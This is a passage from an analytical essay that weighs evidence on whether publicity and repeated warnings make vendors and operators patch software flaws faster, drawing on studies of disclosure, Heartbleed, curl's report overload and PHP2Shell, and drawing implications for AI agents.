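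The 35-day estimate also comes largely from comparing one set of flaws with a different, smaller set. Finders disclosed two thirds of the 1,429 pairs instantly, so fewer than 500 had any private period. For the instant disclosures, nobody could compare how the vendor handled the flaw before and after it became public.

The result still has value, because two of the biases would hide an effect of disclosure and the study found a large one anyway. But the estimate of 2.5 is less precise than it looks, and a reanalysis of data from the same group of researchers shows how easily the answer can change.

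### A reanalysis with its sign the wrong way round

In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), the programmer Derek Jones analyzed data that Arora and his co-authors had made available. He first drew survival curves, which show what share of flaws remains unpatched over time. Public flaws survived longer than secret ones, the opposite of what the pressure argument predicts. Jones suspected that severity explained the difference, since finders tend to report the most severe flaws privately and vendors hurry to fix those.

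To adjust for this, Jones fitted a Cox model, which estimates the rate at which an event happens, in this case the release of a patch. A positive coefficient means that patches come sooner. His coefficient for private disclosure was positive, and it remained positive, at 0.3, after he averaged over severity and year. Since e to the power 0.3 is about 1.35, vendors patched privately disclosed flaws at a 35% higher rate, so the waits were shorter. Jones instead concluded that these patches took 35% longer to appear, which would support Arora's result.

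Two other coefficients in the same output, for severity and for open-source vendors, confirm the sign. Both are also positive. If positive meant slower, vendors would have taken longer to patch severe flaws, and open-source vendors would have taken longer than others. Arora and his co-authors found the opposite on both counts. The corrected reading also fits Jones's own survival curves. He later added that a better model showed a 63% longer wait for private disclosure. If he read its coefficients the same way, that figure needs the same correction.

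The average hides a large change over time. For a flaw of average severity, Jones's coefficients give these ratios:

| Period | Patching rate of private flaws divided by that of public flaws |
|---|---|
| Before 2002 | 2.8 |
| 2002 | 1.4 |
| 2003 | 0.7 |

At the start of the period, vendors patched secret flaws almost three times as fast as public ones. By the end, they patched public flaws about 1.4 times as fast as secret ones. This may be because vendors learned during those years to take public reports seriously, though the mix of flaws in the records may also have changed. Jones warned that his model fits the data poorly.

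His results don't refute the published study, partly because he can't have used exactly the same sample. His output counts 2,081 patches, but 1,429 pairs could have produced at most 1,429 first patches. The two analyses may also treat joint releases differently. When a vendor publishes a patch and an advisory on the same morning, an analyst can count the patch as coming before disclosure or as a response to it. Joint releases are common in coordinated disclosure, so this choice could change the ratio a lot.

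Arora's study is still the better guide because its model is more careful and adjusts for more differences. Disclosure probably sped up patches in the early 2000s, but the figure of 2.5 times is uncertain and may not apply to a company that runs a language model on its own servers in 2026.

### Measuring the tenth article

These studies measure the effect of a flaw first becoming public. They don't measure the effect of later articles about the same flaw, which are the main subject of the dispute about AI agents. Arora's data treat a flaw as public from its first disclosure onward, with no distinction between one that appeared in a single mailing-list post and one that made the evening news.

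Romilla Syed's work on social media comes closest to filling the gap. *Analyzing Software Vendors’ Patch Release Behavior in the Age of Social Media* (Syed, 2017) proposes a hazard model that relates patch times to a vulnerability's exposure on social media and to the characteristics of the flaw and the alerts. Syed reasons that more exposure raises the risk of attack, which gives the vendor a reason to patch sooner, but the conference abstract gives no estimate. A journal article, *Exposure of software vulnerabilities on Twitter* (2025), addresses the same question.

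Counting posts is a real improvement on a yes-or-no measure of publicity, but the counts can mislead. Like journalists, people on social media favour dangerous flaws in popular products. They also post when the patch comes out, so a researcher has to exclude everything written on or after that day. If a flaw attracts posts because criminals are already using it, the attacks rather than the posts may have made the vendor hurry.

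A better test would take flaws that had been public for months and then received coverage for an unrelated reason, such as a conference accepting a talk or a slow news week. If vendors patched those flaws sooner than similar ones that received no such coverage, the coverage probably caused the difference. Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs came close to this test because he chose the dates to suit a blog series, but he also warned vendors in advance and had no comparison group.

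The outcome is also harder to define for agents. A hazard model needs an event with a date, but OpenAI's link filter for ChatGPT went through several versions, and a researcher would have to decide which one counted as the patch. Choosing the first version rather than the last would make OpenAI look quick instead of slow.

### What the stock market charged for a flaw

Publicity can press a vendor to act only if the vendor bears some cost from it. In Arora's model, that cost is the fraction of customers' losses that the vendor bears, and stock prices roughly indicate whether that fraction is above zero. In *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal (2005) collected 146 announcements about 18 publicly traded vendors over more than five years. They searched national newspapers and industry sources such as CERT, so theirs is one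 of the few studies whose data include press coverage.

They used an event study, a standard finance method that estimates how a share would normally have moved on the day of an announcement, given the rest of the market, and subtracts this from how it actually moved. A single share's daily movements are too erratic to show the effect of one announcement, but the noise tends to cancel out over 146 of them. On average, a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value that day, or $0.86 billion. These figures imply a typical company worth about $137 billion, so very large companies such as Microsoft must have weighed heavily in the sample.

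Vendors lost about 0.8 percentage points more if they had no patch ready when a flaw was announced. That gives a company a strong reason to finish its patch before a known publication date, and it fits the view that much of disclosure's effect comes from the threat of it. Vendors also lost more over severe flaws than mild ones, and about 0.75 points more over flaws that exposed confidential data than over those that didn't. This last difference suggests that investors would worry more about an AI agent that leaks data than one that crashes.

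Telang and Wattal found no extra market penalty when an outsider, rather than the vendor, discovered the flaw, so companies that announced their own flaws did no worse on the market than those that waited for someone else to do it. That is mildly encouraging for vendors who publish their own incidents, though regulators may also respond, as the European Commission did with OpenAI.

The study can't show whether investors tire of such news. They should react only to what they don't already know, and Telang and Wattal considered that markets might come to expect flaws and stop responding to each one. The study covered 146 announcements for 18 vendors, an average of about eight each, and prices still fell, but each announcement concerned a new flaw. Investors would learn little from a tenth article on prompt injection, so it would probably affect the share price much less. The effect also doesn't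 apply to a start-up like Cline, which has no publicly traded shares.

Vendors also patched faster when they faced legislative pressure, according to *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012). The study applied a survival model much like Arora's to data from the US National Vulnerability Database, a government response team and vendors' websites. It also found faster patches for flaws that expose or corrupt data than for flaws that make a service unavailable, which roughly matches what investors punished. Press coverage may influence vendors through legislators as well as customers, in which case its effect on patch times could take years to appear.

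### More flaws in 2026, at the same pace

Attention alone does not seem to have made vendors faster in 2026, when AI tools uncovered so many flaws that security people began to speak of a "Vulnpocalypse." Amine Lbath and co-authors measured the increase in *SoK*, the November 2026 survey that also gave the low fix rates for reports sent in bulk. Organizations published 89,749 CVE records between January and October, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July through October 2026.

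Vendors took about as long as ever to fix disclosed flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors privately, gives each vendor 120 days to fix a flaw. Lbath and co-authors sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median wait was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that quarter's data covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. That is too few to show that vendors are slowing down, though it could be an early sign.

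The median stayed just under the deadline for 11 years, which suggests that many vendors plan their work around the deadline. They could evidently fix some flaws sooner, since Google's Chrome team took a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 to fix flaws reported by outsiders. But the initiative covers many vendors and kinds of product, and an average repair may simply take a hundred days. Project Zero will start to shorten its own deadline in February 2027, which should help to separate the two explanations. If vendors then fix the flaws it reports correspondingly sooner, the old deadline was determining how long they took.

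The Zero Day Initiative figures also cover only flaws that vendors fixed, so the median would not rise if vendors ignored more reports. And as the example with the day-45 deadline showed, pressure can speed up many slow fixes without changing the median.

Part of the increase in CVE records is good news, because vendors have been running AI tools on their own code and shipping the fixes. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for records from third parties. A record often appears together with its patch, so twice as many records doesn't mean twice as many unpatched flaws.

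Lbath and co-authors consider the growth consistent with the arrival of AI tools but leave open how much of it those tools explain. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder. Most records list no tool, so the true share is higher, but nobody knows by how much. The steady repair times are also ambiguous, because greater pressure and greater overload could have cancelled each other out, or neither may have had much effect.

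Attackers didn't obviously speed up either. CISA catalogues flaws that criminals are known to have used. Among flaws added within 90 days of their CVE record, the median gap between record and listing was two to five days in every year since 2022. A patch that comes 35 days sooner because of disclosure won't protect customers if attackers need only a few days. Keeping a flaw secret doesn't guarantee protection either. In the October 2026 case of a flaw in the programming language PHP, three parties reported it within six weeks, and attacks began before the embargo ended.

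### Careful reports and bulk reports

How a report reaches the people who can fix the flaw seems to matter at least as much as whether the public knows about it. *SoK* compares several programmes that send reports to software owners. Two of them, OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, automatically feed open-source code strange inputs until it crashes. OSS-Fuzz works inside the projects' own development process, and syzbot tests the Linux kernel.

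| Programme | How reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Inside the owner's workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
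| Anthropic, after a security firm's review | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW, through HackerOne | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Outside maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of the flaws in carefully selected reports but only 5 to 26% of those in bulk reports. Publicity doesn't explain the gap. Kernel developers fixed only about a quarter of syzbot's findings within 90 days, even though syzbot lists them on a public dashboard.

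Lbath and co-authors warn that the way the reports were sent may not explain the whole difference. The programmes look at different software, and their reports differ in severity and in how many are valid. The age of a report also matters, because a maintainer who received one in October had little time to act by early November. The two Anthropic rows come closest to a fair comparison because one company sent both sets of reports, but the flaws that went to a firm for review may have been more serious.

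Syzbot's figures date from 2019 to 2023, before language models found many flaws, so the common factor is probably that reports are produced faster than anyone can read them. The same could happen with AI agents. Test teams can already produce thousands of successful prompt injections, and if they send each one to the vendor, the results will probably be closer to the bottom of this table than the top.

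### How reports overwhelmed curl

Curl, a small project, shows how report overload affects the people who receive the reports. It is a free tool for transferring data over networks, and it comes built into macOS and Windows. Six people handle its security reports and are not paid for that role. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty with HackerOne, so a valid report could earn money.

Language models made it easy to write vulnerability reports that looked valid. According to *SoK*, the curl team could confirm only about 5% of the reports it received in 2025. Each false report could take hours to disprove, because a careful maintainer can't dismiss a claim about a memory error without checking the code. The project stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026, which *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

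From March onwards, the junk reports went away, but the team was still overloaded. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team confirmed 15 or 16% of them, three times the 2025 share. That left roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix, a workload that filtering out bad reports does not reduce.

In October, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), announced the fixes waiting for the next release in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The release shipped with 24. According to *curl 8.23.0*, these brought the total number of security fixes in the project's 30 years to 239, so a tenth of them came in a single release after 42 days of work.

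The curl team had already found that it needed a rest, and it refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. Stenberg wrote that the maintainers felt relief within days and returned to reviewing new features and filling gaps in the documentation, which the reports had pushed aside. No emergency forced them to return early. He expected a backlog of reports in August, with more duplicates than usual, and admitted that nobody could yet tell whether attackers had gained from the break. Other open-source projects followed curl's example. During such a break, someone who finds a serious flaw has nobody to report it to.

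The overload at curl came from a cash reward and cheap AI tools, not news coverage, so it is evidence that overload is real and harmful, but not that publicity causes it. Famous weaknesses may also attract people who want credit for finding another example. In 2026, first-time finders received 70% of the credits in CVE records that named anyone, up from 51% the year before, and a maintainer can't judge an unknown sender by past reports. But nobody has measured how many of these newcomers arrived because of news coverage.

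Curl has responded by handling fewer reports privately. It currently offers no reward and lets people report anything below high severity openly on GitHub, where others can see the report and avoid repeating it. Only flaws of high severity or above must still be reported privately. The Linux kernel developers made a similar decision about bugs found with AI, for a similar reason.

Even while overloaded, the team recognized an emergency. One of the flaws waiting in the autumn was of high severity, a rating curl had given to only two published flaws since 2021. Stenberg and the others brought the release forward by a few weeks to fix it. No journalist had written about the flaw when they decided to hurry, and they kept the details secret until the fix was out.

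## Famous and obscure flaws: who installs the fix?

A released fix protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. If publicity helps at this stage, famous flaws should disappear from the internet faster than equally dangerous but obscure ones.

### Three rounds of OpenSSL flaws in 2014

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic for a large part of the web. On April 7, 2014, its developers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a feature that lets two computers check that they are still connected. One computer sends a short message, states its length and gets the same message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys. The security firm Codenomicon, one of the two groups that found the flaw, gave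 it a name, a logo and a website, and television news soon covered it.

OpenSSL's developers released more security fixes in June and August. Secunia, a Danish company that sold vulnerability management, counted how many products received patches each time. The table combines figures from The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo* and CIO's *Catchy nicknames prompt more patching of vulnerabilities*.

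| OpenSSL flaw | Products patched | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, April 2014 | 600, from over 100 vendors | 40 days |
| June 2014 | 800 | Not stated |
| August 2014 | 50 at first, from 20 vendors, then 75 | 100 days |

Kasper Lindgaard, Secunia's research director, thought vendors should have patched around 200 products for the August flaw. By that estimate, they had patched about 38% of them after 100 days. The Register inferred that nothing got done because nobody was publicizing the flaw.

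The counts are weaker evidence for that than they look. Secunia gave no estimate of how many products had Heartbleed, so 600 could be nearly all of them or only a third. The June flaw also received more patches than Heartbleed despite getting less publicity, the opposite of what we would expect if publicity led to more patches. This is probably because it affected older versions of OpenSSL that never had Heartbleed, so more products needed the patch.

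Lindgaard called the August flaw and Heartbleed comparable in severity. The Register added that Heartbleed only leaked information, whereas one of the later flaws could have let attackers run code, which is usually worse. But Heartbleed was very easy to exploit and could expose a server's private keys. A vendor that acted quickly on Heartbleed and slowly in August may have judged Heartbleed more dangerous.

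Alarm fatigue could explain the August figure, but the June figure counts against it, since vendors patched more products after the second alarm than after the first. The simpler explanation is that few customers heard about the August flaw and asked for a patch. Lindgaard blamed vendors, especially small ones, for having no mature process for handling flaws. Shellshock, a heavily publicized flaw found in another widely used program that September, could have helped separate these explanations, but Secunia's published counts don't include it. Vendors would have sped up if the August flaw had just received too little publicity, but not if they were tired of alarms.

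### How fast websites patched Heartbleed

Secunia counted the patches that vendors released. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues studied whether operators installed the fix for one famous flaw in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanning the internet for vulnerable servers from 48 hours after the disclosure. They estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular had originally been vulnerable. By the first scan, 11.5% still were, so operators had fixed between half and four fifths of the vulnerable sites in two days. All of the 100 most popular sites were safe by then.

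After two weeks progress almost stopped. On June 4, 3.1% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable.

Attackers were nearly as quick as the best operators. Traffic recordings from several research networks showed no attempts to exploit Heartbleed before the disclosure. The first attempt came less than 22 hours afterward, and attempts from almost 700 sources followed that month, though the busiest sources belonged to services that let people test whether a site was vulnerable. This fits the assumption in Arora's model that disclosure attracts attackers. It also means a site that patched within a week had still been exposed for most of that week.

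Durumeric and colleagues also compared Heartbleed with a serious flaw from 2008, when a mistake in the Debian version of OpenSSL made encryption keys easy to guess. Operators patched Heartbleed somewhat faster. The researchers thought publicity had probably helped, but they couldn't isolate the cause. Administrators' tools and habits may also have improved in the six years between the two flaws.

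Patching wasn't enough, because an attacker might already have stolen the site's private key. Operators also had to generate a new key, get a new certificate (the file that proves a site's identity to browsers) and revoke the old one. Among the popular sites found vulnerable in the first scan, 73% had the patch within a month, but only 10% had replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate didn't protect them. Operators had replaced certificates faster after the Debian flaw, probably because they knew for certain that their keys were weak. Heartbleed only made theft possible, and many operators evidently decided the extra work wasn't worth it or didn't know they had to do it.

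Ten networks, most run by hosting or cloud companies, contained 57% of the vulnerable servers. When several of these companies patched their machines on April 22 and 23, the share of the internet's encrypted servers that were vulnerable fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a single day.

### The notification experiment

Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues began emailing the people responsible for servers that were still vulnerable. They randomly divided 4,648 addresses, covering about 150,000 machines, into two groups. The first group received the email on April 28 and the second on May 7, so the second served as a control for nine days. The email listed the recipient's vulnerable machines, explained the flaw and linked to a guide. The table shows the share of contacts who had patched at least one machine on their list.

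| Time after the first emails | Notified group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The emails increased patching by 12.7 percentage points, or 47%, within eight days. Because the groups were randomly assigned, the emails almost certainly caused the difference. The second group caught up after receiving its emails, and patching in both groups levelled off at around 57%.

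By then, Heartbleed had been world news for three weeks. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about the flaw and said their organizations had acted on it before the email arrived. They usually explained that somebody else controlled the machines that were still vulnerable, or that their own scans had missed them. The email therefore probably worked by telling operators which machines to fix rather than by convincing them that Heartbleed was dangerous.

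This is some of the best evidence that one more warning about a well-known flaw can help, at least among professionals and when the warning contains new information about their own systems. It is weaker evidence about the final outcome. Because the control group also received the email, nobody knows whether that group would have reached 57% without it. A contact with a hundred vulnerable machines counted as a success after patching one. The 17 people in the survey had already replied positively to the email, so they were probably more diligent than most.

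Durumeric and colleagues raised the possibility that Heartbleed's fame may have made the emails more persuasive. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tested notices on more than 24,000 domains. Earlier experiments had already shown that such messages help a significant fraction of operators but leave the vast majority of systems unpatched.

### IBM's claim that the name made no difference

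Cobb (2015), writing for IBM, argued that knowing the name "Heartbleed" didn't increase the patch rate. She compared Heartbleed with a flaw in Apache Cordova, a toolkit for building phone apps. Three months after the Cordova flaw was disclosed, 41% of banking apps had the fix, compared with just over half of the servers affected by Heartbleed after two months. She considered this difference slight.

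Even at face value, these figures show that Heartbleed patching got further in less time. They also compare phone apps with web servers, which different people update in different ways, so they can't isolate the effect of a name. The "just over half" figure also depends on when the counting started. Zeus News reproduced the results of an early scan by the security researcher Robert Graham, who found 615,268 vulnerable machines and another 330,531 that had the heartbeat feature turned on but resisted the attack. He inferred that operators had already patched about a third of the machines. If IBM started counting from a scan like his and operators then fixed half of the remaining machines, they had fixed about two thirds in total.

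In Durumeric's scan of April 24, 56% of the hosts still vulnerable were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras, and administrators probably had no way to patch many of them at the time. Operators of popular websites could usually install the fix, and 87 to 94% of the vulnerable sites in that group were safe within two months.

The devices help to explain why Heartbleed lasted so long. If a camera's maker has stopped releasing updates, news coverage won't get the camera patched. In 2017 Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, still found over 200,000 vulnerable ones, according to a post by Christopher Robinson for Red Hat.

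Another IBM employee reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Cobb's. Cris Thomas, who worked on its security testing team, told Axios for *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* that his colleagues rarely found Heartbleed or most other branded flaws any more, but found "boring old" MS08-067 and MS17-010 all the time. His examples undermine his point, because both Windows flaws were famous under other names and evidently persisted anyway. The Conficker worm spread through MS08-067, and the WannaCry attack, which forced British hospitals to cancel operations in 2017, used MS17-010.

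### Do operators respond to attention or to risk?

For *Stop the Presses*, Tenable interviewed security managers and analysts about flaws in the news, and most said the coverage had disrupted their normal work. They knew that coverage was a poor guide to technical danger, but they still gave publicized flaws higher priority, partly because customers, regulators and their own executives were asking about them. A company can therefore have good reason to fix a minor but famous flaw quickly, even if another flaw puts its data at greater risk.

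The effect of press coverage is also hard to separate from the effect of the danger itself. In March 2019 the software company Atlassian released a fix for a flaw in Confluence, its tool for shared documents. The press covered the flaw only after someone had published working attack code and criminals had begun using it. A security team that hurried to install the fix then may have been reacting to the attacks rather than to the coverage.

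The interviewees most often mentioned Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors that became public in January 2018. Help Net Security's *How mainstream media coverage affects vulnerability management* describes how executives demanded quick patches before anyone knew how serious the risk was. The patches arrived slowly, and some caused problems of their own. Many teams were so frustrated that they decided to install future patches more slowly. One alarm did make people slower to respond to the next, but the cause was bad patches, not the number of warnings. Teams also got better at judging risks and explaining them to executives, and they could show their value by installing an easy fix for a famous flaw.

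*Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) examines what organizations did, rather than what people remember and choose to say in interviews. It uses 18 years of data on more than 150,000 medium and large US organizations that ran Apache, a popular free web server. The researchers found each organization's Apache version number in copies of websites kept by the Internet Archive. Apache's developers disclosed 28 severe vulnerabilities over that period.

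Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found that 57% of the organizations used software versions with severe vulnerabilities when safe versions were available. About 76% had put off an update for a severe flaw for at least six months. Some were probably safer than these figures suggest, because a server's configuration can make a flaw impossible to exploit.

The difficulty of updating explained more of the variation in who updated than the amount an organization stood to lose. Organizations installed small updates and security-only updates faster than complicated ones. NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management*, a summary of the research, shows that organizations using cloud hosting did about 11 percentage points better than others. High-traffic sites did about 5 points worse and financial organizations about 3 points worse, though both have more to lose from an attack. Most of the variation came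 from lasting differences in how regularly organizations update, which industry, location and website features couldn't explain.

Murciano-Goroff and colleagues concluded that if most organizations ignore disclosures, it may be better to release updates with less information about the flaws they fix, because attackers read the details more carefully than customers do. However, the study measured reactions to severe flaws in general and didn't compare flaws that made the news with flaws that didn't, so it can't show that news coverage has no effect. The results do suggest that making an update easier to install would protect more people than describing the danger more vividly.

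### What an official alert adds to a headline

Bitsight, which sells security ratings of companies, tracked 140 vulnerabilities across 101,201 organizations. Al Rashid reports in *A Mere Five Percent of Vulnerable Enterprises Fix Their Issues Every Month* that affected organizations typically fixed a flaw at a rate of 5% a month. At that rate, half would still have the flaw after 14 months. But organizations fixed 33 of the 140 flaws much faster. The table shows how those 33 relate to alerts and advisories from CISA and to discussion on Twitter.

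| Attention | Flaws | Fixed unusually fast | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA alert or advisory | 38 | 21 | 55% |
| No CISA alert or advisory | 102 | 12 | 12% |
| Discussed on Twitter | 55 | 21 | 38% |
| Not discussed on Twitter | 85 | 12 | 14% |

Flaws with a CISA notice were 4.7 times as likely to be in the fast group, and flaws discussed on Twitter were 2.7 times as likely. Al Rashid writes that the notices "boost" quick repairs, but this is only a correlation. CISA tends to issue notices about flaws in widely used products that criminals are already exploiting, and many companies would have hurried to fix those anyway. A fairer comparison would be between exploited flaws with notices and exploited flaws without them, to see whether organizations fixed the first group sooner.

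There are still good reasons to expect an official notice to work better than a headline. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, which is separate from the alerts Bitsight counted, lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. A company's scanner can use the number to find the affected software. The catalogue also sets a date by which US federal agencies must act. SC Media's *Despite increase in vulnerability awareness, patching is gradual* reported that the agencies had until July 21 to patch a Microsoft SharePoint flaw that attackers exploited in July 2025. Companies don't have to meet these deadlines, but a security manager can cite one when asking for permission to take a system offline. A headline usually gives no deadline, and attackers may not be using the flaw it describes.

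Jan Kopriva, an instructor at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, looked for signs of urgency in Shodan's data. The number of vulnerable machines usually declined slowly and steadily, with no sharp drop after a patch came out. In a diary for the SANS Internet Storm Center, he attributes the few sudden drops to organizations retiring old systems. One example is ProxyShell, a group of three Microsoft Exchange flaws that were among the most publicized of 2021. Kopriva only looked briefly at charts, and Shodan doesn't always recognize a patched machine, so he may have missed some early patching. Similarly, many of the fastest operators had already patched Heartbleed by the time of the first scan.

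Newer figures are no more encouraging. Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which uses data from the testing company Veracode, found that the median organization fixes about 10% of its backlog of flaws a month. Half of all flaws are still open after 243 days, or 358 days if they are in code from outside the organization. These figures include many flaws that no criminal has used, so organizations may fix exploited flaws considerably faster.

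Most of the organizations behind this evidence have a commercial interest in what they recommend. Secunia, IBM, Tenable and Bitsight disagree about how much a flaw's fame matters, but each recommends a systematic way of deciding what to patch, and each sells products that offer one. Murciano-Goroff and Durumeric each wrote with other academics, although Durumeric later co-founded Censys, which sells internet scanning.

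### The case against names and logos

Heartbleed's success encouraged other researchers to brand their discoveries. In 2016 the finders of Badlock, a flaw in file-sharing software, ran a full marketing campaign for it. The flaw was much less serious than the campaign implied, and the backlash was quick. Robinson argues in his Red Hat post that such campaigns damage the credibility of later warnings, divert staff from worse problems, and could numb the public. He also notes that Red Hat thought only two of the many branded flaws in 2020 deserved extra explanation for its customers.

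Chris Wysopal, co-founder of Veracode, told Axios that companies without a mature process fix branded flaws first because customers and partners ask about them. At such a company, a minor bug with a logo can delay the fix for a serious one. Tenable says that by 2019 the press was covering nearly every noteworthy flaw, which made coverage less useful for deciding what to fix.

Branding could also delay disclosure if the finders wait for the website to be ready, a concern Cobb raised about Heartbleed. Codenomicon bought heartbleed.com on April 5, two days before Finland's cyber security centre passed the company's report to OpenSSL's main developers. But Google had already told those developers about the flaw on April 1, so Codenomicon's marketing probably didn't delay the patch.

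These are reasonable objections to branding minor flaws, but nobody in this debate has measured the numbness that Robinson fears. Names are also useful because people can easily confuse two CVE numbers that differ by a digit. As a compromise, CERT/CC has suggested having a program give each flaw a neutral, random name.

Public interest fades quickly even when a flaw is serious. TechTarget's *Infosec news cycles* used Google Trends to track how often people searched for security incidents. Searches for "Log4j", a widely used piece of software in which researchers found a severe flaw in December 2021, stayed high for about a month, as did searches for the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. The later drop isn't necessarily alarm fatigue, because someone who has installed the patch has no reason to keep searching. But coverage can't be relied on to reach operators who are still vulnerable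 after a month.

TechTarget also cites Immersive Labs as saying that security teams took an average of two days to deal with Log4j and 96 days to deal with other flaws. Two days is implausibly fast for removing software embedded in thousands of other programs. Immersive Labs sells security training, so the two-day figure more likely measures how quickly teams learned to handle the flaw.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

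The latest famous flaw is in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and its maintainers had known about it for two years. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to develop working attacks that let an outsider run code on a server, and it told the PHP Foundation privately. The two flaws involved became known as PHP2Shell. The maintainers acted because Calif privately showed them a working attack, much as OpenAI acted after Rehberger's second report on ChatGPT's memory.

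The largest web hosts received patches first, and everyone else was supposed to get them on October 21, but word got out early. On the day of the release, Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected reports that the exploits had leaked and listed settings that site owners could change while they waited. One of PHP's core developers warned that only the patch would really help. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to October 17. According to Censys' *PHP2Shell* briefing, government agencies across Europe took websites offline as a precaution. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs.

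The disaster many people expected didn't follow. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public reports of a successful attack on a real organization by the afternoon of October 26. The security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency. Yet one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses, and a researcher at the AI company Perplexity saw 35 attacks succeed against decoy servers he had made easy to exploit.

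In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. Whittaker admits he had expected mass hacking, and he credits its absence to both the coordinated release and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The analyst Adrian Sanabria also thought the industry had been lucky, and hoped the hype had won security teams the support they needed to patch. If it did, the publicity helped prevent the harm that would have justified it, and people who saw only the quiet result may take the next warning less seriously.

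Many site owners had no official patch to install. The PHP developers released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists none for 8.1 or older. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, a post for the security company Mallory, estimated that three in four PHP services that disclose their version run those older versions. Their owners had to move to a newer version, which can break a website, or find an unofficial patch. As with Apache, the organizations facing the most work were probably the least likely to act, however frightening the news was.

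The flaws that followed PHP2Shell may provide a better test of fatigue than PHP2Shell did. On October 26, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported one that didn't get an emergency patch. Another, phpAfterShell, followed in November and reopened a similar line of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). Censys counts PHP installations by version every day, so researchers could compare how quickly the same site owners installed each fix. They would still have to allow for differences in severity and coverage, which Secunia's comparison of the OpenSSL flaws didn't adequately do.

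### What this means for AI agents

The slow decline that Bitsight and Kopriva describe hardly applies to agents that run on the vendor's servers. A few central operators can fix many systems quickly. In the case of Heartbleed, several hosting companies nearly halved the number of vulnerable servers in a day. For vendor-hosted agents, publicity that pushes the vendor to act matters more than publicity that urges customers to update.

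Agents that people install on their own computers are closer to web servers, especially where companies put off updates. A vendor can help those companies by releasing security fixes separately from new features, since organizations installed security-only Apache updates faster.

After a vendor fixes an agent centrally, customers may still need to replace keys and change settings. After Heartbleed, most sites that installed the patch kept their old certificates, which suggests that many customers won't take these steps. If coverage mentions only the vendor's fix, most users may think they have nothing to do.

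Official lists will help only with some specific agent flaws. Prompt injection as a class has no CVE number and no complete remedy, so CISA can't add it to its catalogue and set a date for fixing it. CISA could list a bug in a particular coding agent that criminals were using, if the vendor or somebody else had requested a CVE number for it.

Direct notices look more promising, because the vendor of a hosted agent can often see which customers have chosen dangerous settings. It could tell a customer that one of its agents can read outside email and send files without approval, which is far more specific than a news story about prompt injection. A vendor could easily repeat Durumeric's experiment by sending such a notice to a random half of the customers with risky settings and comparing how many in each half changed those settings.

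## Experiments on repeated warnings

Most repeated warnings contain little new information, unlike the emails that Durumeric and colleagues sent about Heartbleed, which told operators something new about their own machines. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to find out how quickly people stop responding to such warnings, and why.

### Habituation in a brain scanner

Researchers at first inferred habituation from what people did or said. In a 2012 experiment by Krol and co-authors, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings. These explanations are weak evidence, since people often don't know why they clicked. Bravo-Lillo and co-authors (2013) had people click through the same dialog box repeatedly and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

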